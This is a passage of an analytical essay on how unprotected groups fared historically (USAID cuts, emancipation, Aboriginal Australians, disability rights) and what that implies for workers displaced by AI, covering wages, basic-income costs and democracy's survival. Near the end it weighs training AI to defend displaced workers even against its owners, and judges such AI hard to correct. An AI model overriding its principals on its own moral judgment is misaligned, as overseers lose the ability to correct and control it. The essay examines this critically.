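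In June 2025 *The Lancet* published a forecast by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues of the effects of the American aid cuts. They compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes in factors such as income. Death rates were 15% lower with high USAID funding per person than with little or none. From this they estimated that the agency's work had prevented about 92 million deaths over those 21 years. They then simulated the cuts and projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million, including about 4.5 million deaths of children under five.

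This estimate may be too high. USAID often worked alongside other donors and governments that were improving their own health services, so the estimate could include lives saved by those efforts. The past estimate works out at 4.4 million lives saved a year, while Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development estimated about 3.3 million a year for all American aid, using evidence on the cost of saving a life through different programmes. The forecast also assumes that nobody replaces much of the lost money. Even a much smaller effect would mean millions of deaths.

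Evidence of what has happened since is incomplete, because many of the poorest countries do not register most deaths. UNAIDS, the United Nations' HIV agency, found that treatment had held up better than prevention. By late 2025 the number of people receiving drugs to prevent infection had fallen by more than a third in Uganda and by nearly two-thirds in Burundi. The Gates Foundation projected that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. That projection also comes from a model, and aid cuts were not the only cause of the projected rise.

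Congress protected some of the aid. In July 2025 it cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid at the president's request, but senators first removed a $400 million cut to the HIV programme. For 2026 Congress approved $9.4 billion for global health, compared with the $3.8 billion the president had requested. The administration has been negotiating agreements for recipient countries to gradually take over more of the cost.

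Aid based on moral commitment can do a great deal, but the people who depend on it can easily lose it. For about twenty years, the HIV programme kept alive millions of people who had no leverage over the United States. Its religious and political supporters then saved much of its budget, but patients had no say in the decision.

### What made protection last

These failures and the earlier successes differ in who enforced protection, who could defend it and who noticed the cost.

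| Case | Who enforced it | Could those protected vote? | Could they use the courts? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emancipation in the British Caribbean | Magistrates sent from Britain | Hardly any | In a limited way | Planters, whom taxpayers compensated |
| Port Phillip protectorate | Five protectors | No | Courts usually excluded their evidence | Settlers, without compensation |
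| Black voting in the South | Federal troops and prosecutors, until the 1870s | Yes, until states stopped them | Yes, but judges refused to help | White Southern politicians and landowners |
| Schooling for disabled American children | Courts and education officials | Their parents could | Yes | Taxpayers in general |
| American HIV programme | The president and Congress | No | No | Taxpayers in general |

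Enforcement seems to matter most. Britain sent about 100 special magistrates to the colonies to oversee the end of slavery. Many sided with the planters, but they did not depend on the planters for their jobs. Port Phillip had five protectors, and the governor distrusted them. In the South, Black voters kept their leverage only while federal officials protected it. A group that can enforce its own rights is safer, but a group without leverage needs an enforcer whose position does not depend on the people it restrains.

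Protection also lasts longer if ending it would hurt people with votes or money. Disabled Americans and their families became a constituency that politicians wanted to please, and farmers who had rebuilt their barns to comply with California's pork law defended it. When the administration was dismantling USAID, members of Congress from farming states tried to save one food aid programme, which bought American crops, by moving it to the Department of Agriculture. An HIV clinic in Uganda had no comparable group of American voters to defend it.

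Courts help when a protected person, or someone acting for her, can bring a case and officials will obey the ruling. Parents could go back to court if New York neglected the residents of Willowbrook. In the disputes over aid, contractors and charities sued because they had lost money, but the patients who needed the aid were not parties. The Supreme Court left in place an order to pay the groups for work they had already done. It later let the administration withhold about $4 billion that Congress had approved, because the groups probably had no right to sue over it.

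Finally, people object less to a cost that is spread across many people, as with Californian pork. Every settler, by contrast, knew which land he would have to leave. Foreign aid costs each taxpayer little, but many people believe otherwise. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, Americans guessed on average that it took up 26% of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1%.

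## What the cases imply for people whose work AI replaces

If AI comes to do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people, most adults will have nothing to offer an employer and will gain no leverage by striking. We can only forecast whether others would still protect them. The history supports some hope, but it also gives reasons for worry.

### Votes, savings and relatives

People who lose their work to AI would start with more rights than most of the groups in the earlier cases had. Enslaved people in Jamaica could not vote, and the law treated them as property. Most adults in rich democracies can vote, sue and own property, and they would have to lose all of these rights before they were as vulnerable as enslaved people were.

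In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse and most people to become much richer anyway. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that wages are only one source of income and that most families own some assets. If the economy becomes ten times as large and investments grow in step with it, a family with $40,000 in a pension fund ends up with $400,000, while a family with no savings still has none.

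Barnett and his co-authors accept that people without savings might starve, but they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. Governments there spent less than 10% of national income on social programmes in the early twentieth century and now spend between 15% and 35%. The rich would presumably have stopped this increase if they could, so Barnett and his co-authors infer that the rich have little control over politics.

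This is good evidence about governments that answer to voters. Much of the money goes to retired people, who vote in large numbers, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. The evidence is weaker on what governments would do if voting no longer influenced them.

*Life after work* also compares humanity after automation to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, whose minimum pension is more than $5,700 a month. Qataris have little say in who governs them, so their pensions are some evidence that rulers will share wealth without elections. But there are only a few hundred thousand Qataris to share it with, and migrants get far less, so a person's share depends heavily on whether the law counts them as a citizen.

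Another reason for hope is that nearly everyone with power would have relatives and friends among the displaced, though these ties may help less than they helped disabled children, whose parents could vote and sue. Disability can affect any family, and few families can pay for a lifetime of care, so even well-off parents had reason to want public schools and services. Someone who owns a large share of an AI company could support all their relatives privately and would not need a law that also helped strangers.

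### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett had made a gloomier forecast about wages earlier that year in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), which considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every job. He guessed there was about a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall too low to keep a person alive, and a two in three chance that they would within 100 years.

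His argument depends on things that investment cannot produce more of, such as land. As an invented example, suppose output equals L^0.5 × K^0.3 × W^0.2, where L is labour (including AI workers), K is machinery and buildings, and W is land. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed, output grows about 40-fold. But a hundred times as many workers now share the part of output that goes to labour, so the wage falls by about 60%.

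Better technology can offset this. In the example, it would have to make everything two and a half times as productive to keep wages where they were. Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years, but expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. If AI workers could run for less than the cost of a person's food, wages could stay below that level.

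Barnett was writing about wages rather than well-being, and he said people could still live well on investments, government payments or charity. *The future of humanity is in management*, a reply published by Roots of Progress, called it absurd to imagine that the most advanced economy in history would let everyone starve. It expected governments to provide welfare and people to move up into supervising AI, until humanity became something like a board of directors for the economy.

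In the discussion of that reply, one commenter defended Barnett's logic. In the past, even someone who had lost everything could usually find an employer with a selfish reason to pay for their work. If that reason disappears, a person with no property could starve unless someone chooses to help. The commenter did not expect this to happen, because in a rich enough world one person could pay to feed everybody else, and worried more that democracy might be less stable once human labour was unimportant.

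The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages, but it makes the commenter's worry about democracy more pressing. It assumes that computing power keeps growing and can eventually do any job. A worker is then paid what it would cost to do the same work by computer. Wages stop rising but need not fall to nothing, while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If workers receive half of all income today and the economy grows a hundredfold while their wages stay the same, they will receive 0.5%. They could be as well off as they are now, but a general strike would barely reduce output.

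### What it would cost to keep everyone alive

A rough calculation shows how rich the world would have to be before feeding everyone became cheap. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) puts the extreme poverty line at $3.00 per person per day, in international dollars at 2021 prices. An international dollar at 2021 prices buys what one US dollar bought in the United States that year. The $3.00 typically covers food, clothing and shelter by the standards of the poorest countries.

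A poverty-line income of $3.00 a day comes to $1,095 a year. World output per person in the same prices was $21,405 in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). Paying everyone alive a poverty-line income would take 1,095 ÷ 21,405, or 5.1% of world output. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* puts total output at $152.4 trillion for 2021. With that year's population of about 7.9 billion, the share is slightly higher, at 5.7%.

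Two estimates from Kaufmann and Pape give an idea of how much people have been willing to give up for outsiders. They put the cost of Britain's campaign against the slave trade at 1.78% of national income a year, and the cost of untied foreign aid from rich countries between 1975 and 1996 at 0.23%.

| Income per day | Share of world output in 2024 | Growth in output per person before the share falls to 1.78% | Growth before it falls to 0.23% |
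|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 5.1% | 2.9 times | 22 times |
| $4.20 | 7.2% | 4.0 times | 31 times |
| $8.30 | 14.2% | 8.0 times | 62 times |

At the 2024 growth rate of 1.9% a year, output per person would take 56 years to grow 2.9-fold and about 165 years to grow 22-fold. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, these times would fall to 11 and 33 years. Barnett and his co-authors call a tenfold increase in output a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. Paying the lowest income would then take 0.5% of output, a much smaller share than British abolition cost but twice the share that went to untied aid.

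The lower benchmark may be the better guide. Most of the British cost was income that merchants and manufacturers never earned. The items that passed through the Treasury (patrols and diplomacy, compensation, and lost customs revenue) came to only 0.22%. A basic income would also have to come out of taxes or profits.

The sum overstates the burden in one way, because people with investments would also receive the payment and could return it in tax. But $3.00 a day would not cover the rent on a room in most American cities, and living on it would be a catastrophe for someone used to a wage in a rich country.

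Citizens of rich countries can hope for much more than the 0.23% of income that goes to foreign aid, since their governments already spend many times that share on them. But if AI replaces a garment worker in Bangladesh and the profits go to companies in the United States and China, she will depend on foreigners, and the foreign aid figure is more relevant to her.

So far, being able to afford help has not been enough to ensure that people get it. About 838 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2022. Even if they had no income at all, giving each of them $3.00 a day would have cost about 0.6% of world output. War and bad government explain some of this poverty, and money alone would not end it, but donors could have done far more.

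### If land becomes expensive

The sum also assumes that the things people need stay as cheap as they are now. Barnett's model gives a reason to doubt this. In the example with invented figures, landowners always receive a fifth of output, so when output grows 40-fold, rent on each acre does too. People need land for homes and food, and they would compete for it with AI's data centres and power stations.

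Suppose that 60 cents of the $3.00 ultimately pays for land, through rent and the price of food, and that the price of land rises in proportion to output. If output per person grows tenfold, the land costs $6.00 and everything else still costs $2.40, so the same standard of living takes $8.40 a day. That is 1.4% of output, compared with 0.5% if land prices had stayed the same. However rich the world becomes, the share cannot fall below about 1%, so it never gets as low as the share given as untied aid.

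Land might not become so expensive. AI companies could build in deserts or at sea, where few people want to live, and better farming could grow the same food on fewer acres. If prices did rise, homeowners would gain and tenants would lose. But if land and energy become the main limits on what AI can produce, each person will take up resources that somebody could use more profitably. The cost of protecting people would then include what owners could have earned by using those resources for AI. Aboriginal Australians were in a similar position when settlers wanted their hunting grounds for sheep.

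### How competition affects generosity

A country that supports its displaced citizens may also fall behind one that does not. How far it falls behind depends on whether it pays them a fixed amount or a fixed share.

Suppose two countries each reinvest 40% of their output in AI, and every $100 they invest adds $50 a year to output, so both grow by 20% a year. One of them decides to keep its people alive by spending a fixed amount on them every year, equal to 5% of its first year's output, and takes the money from its investment budget. That amount becomes a smaller share of output as the economy grows, and the country never falls more than an eighth behind its rival. If it instead gives its people 5% of each year's output, it grows by 17.5% a year. After 20 years its economy is about a third smaller than its rival's, and the gap keeps widening.

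This kind of competition would therefore still let governments provide subsistence, but would make it harder for them to promise people a share in growth. Rivals did not force Britain to abandon its campaign against slavery, even though Britain lost most of its share of world sugar production. But sugar was only one industry, and Britain remained the leading naval power. A government that feared losing a war to a neighbour with a larger AI industry would find generosity harder to justify. Britain faced a similar pressure in 2025, when it cut foreign aid to pay for defence.

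### Advocates would lose their power too

Groups without leverage have usually depended on advocates who had some. British Dissenters held the balance of power between two parties. Manufacturers had grown rich. The parents of disabled children paid taxes and voted, and the shoppers who helped hens could shop elsewhere. AI could weaken all these kinds of advocates at the same time as the people they might speak for. For example, a boycott by people living on a small government payment would put little pressure on a company that sells mainly to other companies.

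Protection has also been slow. Fifty-one years passed between the founding of the London committee against the slave trade and the end of apprenticeship, and the boys who climbed chimneys waited 87 years for a law that worked. If Barnett's shorter forecast is right, people may have 20 years or less. They still have leverage, so they could secure guarantees before they need them, as disabled Americans and their families did when they obtained rights that courts could enforce.

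Workers might not see in time that they need to act. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers within twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on their own jobs. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, examines an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which elites no longer depend on other people for labour, new ideas or military strength. Elites would then have no reason to support a basic income and a strong incentive to stop paying for public schools. Workers would have lost the leverage that strikes give them, while a few AI companies could threaten whole countries by cutting off services that their economies need.

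### Whether the vote would survive

The hopeful argument depends so heavily on votes that it would fail if democracy did. *Is Democracy a Fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that democracy will probably recede. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Trends that have lasted two centuries often reverse. Several Greek city-states, for example, were close to democratic for a couple of hundred years before democracy disappeared there.

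Garfinkel also considers why democracy spread when it did, drawing on work by Acemoglu and Robinson. In a farming society, the rich own land, which the poor can easily seize and divide. A car factory is worth little in pieces, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad, so industrial elites have less to fear from voters. They also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools that produce skilled workers. And they have more to fear from denying people the vote, because crowds gather easily in cities, mass armies give ordinary people weapons, and unrest disrupts long supply chains.

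Automation would undo most of this. Strikes and protests would no longer harm elites, and elites would have more to lose from elections. Many voters would live on welfare and might demand a larger share, and the rich could no longer say that they had earned their wealth or that taking it would damage the economy. Garfinkel suggests that the present is a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions happen to favour democracy.

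Garfinkel put the chance at about 80% that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. A commenter replied that Garfinkel's "often" could mean anything, since many trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then continued for much longer, and suggested staying closer to 50% until someone counted them. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of historical trends but warned that records of early periods probably omit many short-lived ones.

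The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy with an income per person higher than Argentina's in 1975 had ever fallen. If wealth itself protects democracy, the wealth AI creates should make it safer. But all those countries needed their citizens' work, so their record cannot show whether wealth or the need for workers kept them democratic. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) raises a similar worry, that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

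Black Southerners' loss of the vote is a more direct warning. Louisiana removed almost all of its Black voters from the rolls within a few years, although landowners still needed their labour. It could do this because white voters and the federal government allowed it. A government that wanted to exclude most of its population would need far more force or deception, though AI might provide both.

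### Replies to gradual disempowerment

Some critics doubt that losing economic relevance would be so dangerous. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen responds to the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them. He argues that any one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but people are hardly ever exploited this way, except perhaps extreme criminals, because the rest of society does not collude. Rich people rarely collude with one another, he says, and American and Chinese AI systems seem unlikely to. He therefore expects checks and balances to last.

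People whose work AI replaces could be neglected even if nobody organises against them. Where coercion has lasted, the powerful have often cooperated, as when Estonian landlords helped one another recover runaway serfs. In Australia, by contrast, thousands of settlers each took the land they wanted, often against the instructions of the government in London, and together they left Aboriginal people with very little. Companies that each stop hiring people could have a similar effect.

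Another common reply is that other institutions would correct the problem. If companies stop serving people, governments can regulate them, and if governments fail, public opinion can change them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which the burden moves from one institution to another. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but AI makes the economy, the state and culture less reliant on people at the same time, so each move puts more strain on whichever is supposed to preserve people's influence.

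Foreign aid is a small example of this. In 2025 the courts and Congress each saved some American aid from cuts, but patients abroad depended on others to defend it.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the assumption by Kulveit and his co-authors that needing people has kept institutions broadly aligned with people's interests. If that alignment was weaker than they suppose, the rest of their argument needs re-examining too. Much history supports this objection, since serf-owners and planters needed people and treated them terribly. But the objection doesn't make the future safer. If needing people only sometimes led institutions to treat them well, then other things such as votes, law and moral commitment must have done more to protect them, and people will need those protections to last through the change.

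*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also discusses a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo on how the loss of influence could become permanent. People are slower than AI, so they hand more decisions over to it. As they practise less, they lose the skills to make those decisions, and eventually cannot resist even if they want to. This would affect advocates too. Thomas Fowell Buxton could chair a parliamentary inquiry because he and his allies understood how the colonies worked.

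### Whose commitment would count

If displaced workers have no leverage, their protection will depend on how much people with power care about them. In the inequality, m is the average of that concern, weighted by each person's power. This average changes slowly when power is spread among millions of people, but it could change suddenly if a few owners of AI held most of the power.

Suppose five owners hold equal power. One has a concern of 0.5 for the displaced and the other four each have a concern of 0.05, so m is 0.14. If the generous owner dies and leaves everything to an heir who cares as little as the other four, m falls to 0.05. The displaced lose almost two-thirds of the concern that protected them, even though they have done nothing differently and none of the other owners has changed their mind.

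If the owners are very rich, even weak concern for others could be enough to secure a minimum income, because they would hardly notice the expense. But giving people a real say over land, energy or the law would reduce the owners' control, however rich they were. Captured wild horses in the United States are well fed, but the Bureau of Land Management decides where they live. The government spends about $1,700 a year on each horse, more than a person on the World Bank's lowest poverty line has to live on.

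Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone almost never leads a society to make large sacrifices, and that societies are most likely to make them as part of a programme to reform themselves. British Dissenters fought slavery largely because they thought it was corrupting England. Owners or officials may likewise do more for displaced workers if they believe that neglecting them would corrupt their own country, though that belief would do less for workers abroad.

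Officials could help people whose work AI replaces by enforcing laws that protect them. The magistrates Britain sent to the Caribbean did not depend on the planters for their jobs, which made the law more likely to be enforced. An official who regulates an AI company today depends on taxpayers and voters. If the government came to rely on that company for most of its revenue and for running its army, the official would in effect depend on the company, like a magistrate whose job depended on the planters.

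Religious groups supplied much of the commitment in earlier cases, and they do not need their members to be useful to an employer. Pope Leo XIV's teaching letter *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) addresses unemployment as part of the dignity of work during the move to digital technology. A church can keep a moral question alive for a long time, but it may not be able to make a government listen. Bishop Galen's sermon worried Nazi officials because they needed Catholic soldiers and their families, and a government with robot soldiers would have less reason to worry.

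The AI systems themselves might hold some commitment. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, the way developers train those systems will determine whether they can also refuse.

OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue it autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company reasons that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

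Within the limits OpenAI sets, a model built this way treats people mostly according to how much the person instructing it cares about them. If an indifferent owner tells it to run a business at the lowest cost, little would lead it to keep people employed or share the profits with them.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models is more explicit about power. It asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals would restore one of the checks on power that people lose when AI replaces them. But a developer can retrain a model far more easily than a ruler can change the minds of an army, and a ruler could choose a model without such training. Refusal would also do little to prevent a slow loss of income and influence if every step was legal.

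Developers could go further and train AI to defend displaced workers even against its owners. Such an AI would have its own moral commitment, as abolitionists did. But it would be very hard to correct if it misunderstood what people needed, and abolitionists often misunderstood the people they were trying to help. Anyone who wants AI to stay under human control therefore has to accept that displaced workers will depend mainly on the people who control it.

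### The closest precedent

Each of these cases resembles displacement by AI in some respects.

| Case | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Australians after 1835 | Newcomers wanted their land and had little use for most of them as workers | They had no vote, and few settlers saw them as equals |
| Black Southerners after 1877 | They had the vote and lost it | Landowners still needed their work |
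| Disabled people who cannot work | Their support costs taxpayers money every year | They are a minority, and anyone may come to need the same help |
| Children after they left the factories | People protected them although they earned nothing | Their parents had wages, and they grew up to work and vote |
| Samurai after 1868 | New weapons made their skills unnecessary | They were few, and many found other careers |
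| Africans on American HIV treatment | They depended on people who did not need them | They were foreigners to the government that paid |
| Working horses after the tractor | Machines did their work for less than the cost of their feed | Horses had never had leverage |

Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for his catastrophic outcome. The comparison fits best if AI makes land and energy scarce and the owners of AI feel little connection to everyone else. It seems too pessimistic a starting point for citizens of a rich democracy, because they help make the laws they live under, whereas indigenous peoples had no part in making the settlers' laws.

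Carvalho's milder comparison is with the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who could not match conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The new government replaced their stipends, which took about a third of its revenue, with interest-bearing bonds. A conscript army defeated their largest revolt in 1877, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. Their case suggests that a government may buy out people whose work it no longer needs, at least while they can still cause trouble. The form of payment also matters, because a fixed sum is more likely to lose its value than a share in a growing economy.

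For people in rich democracies whose work AI replaces, the closest comparison is probably disabled people who cannot work. For fifty years, American law has required schools to teach even children whom nobody expects to earn a living, despite the considerable expense. The worst possibility also has a precedent in Nazi Germany, which killed disabled patients largely on the grounds that they were unproductive. The comparison cannot show how a society would treat people who could not work if they were the majority and hardly anyone was left working to support them.

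Foreign aid is the better comparison for people in countries that own little AI. It has saved millions of lives, but donors have given a small share of their income and have cut aid when their priorities changed.

Oil states come closest to having governments that do not need their people for revenue. Their treatment of their people varies widely, from Norway to Equatorial Guinea, which suggests that losing economic relevance does not settle how a government treats its people. But even the richest oil states have needed people to pump the oil, run the ministries and guard the palace, and a government with sufficiently capable AI would need nobody for these jobs.
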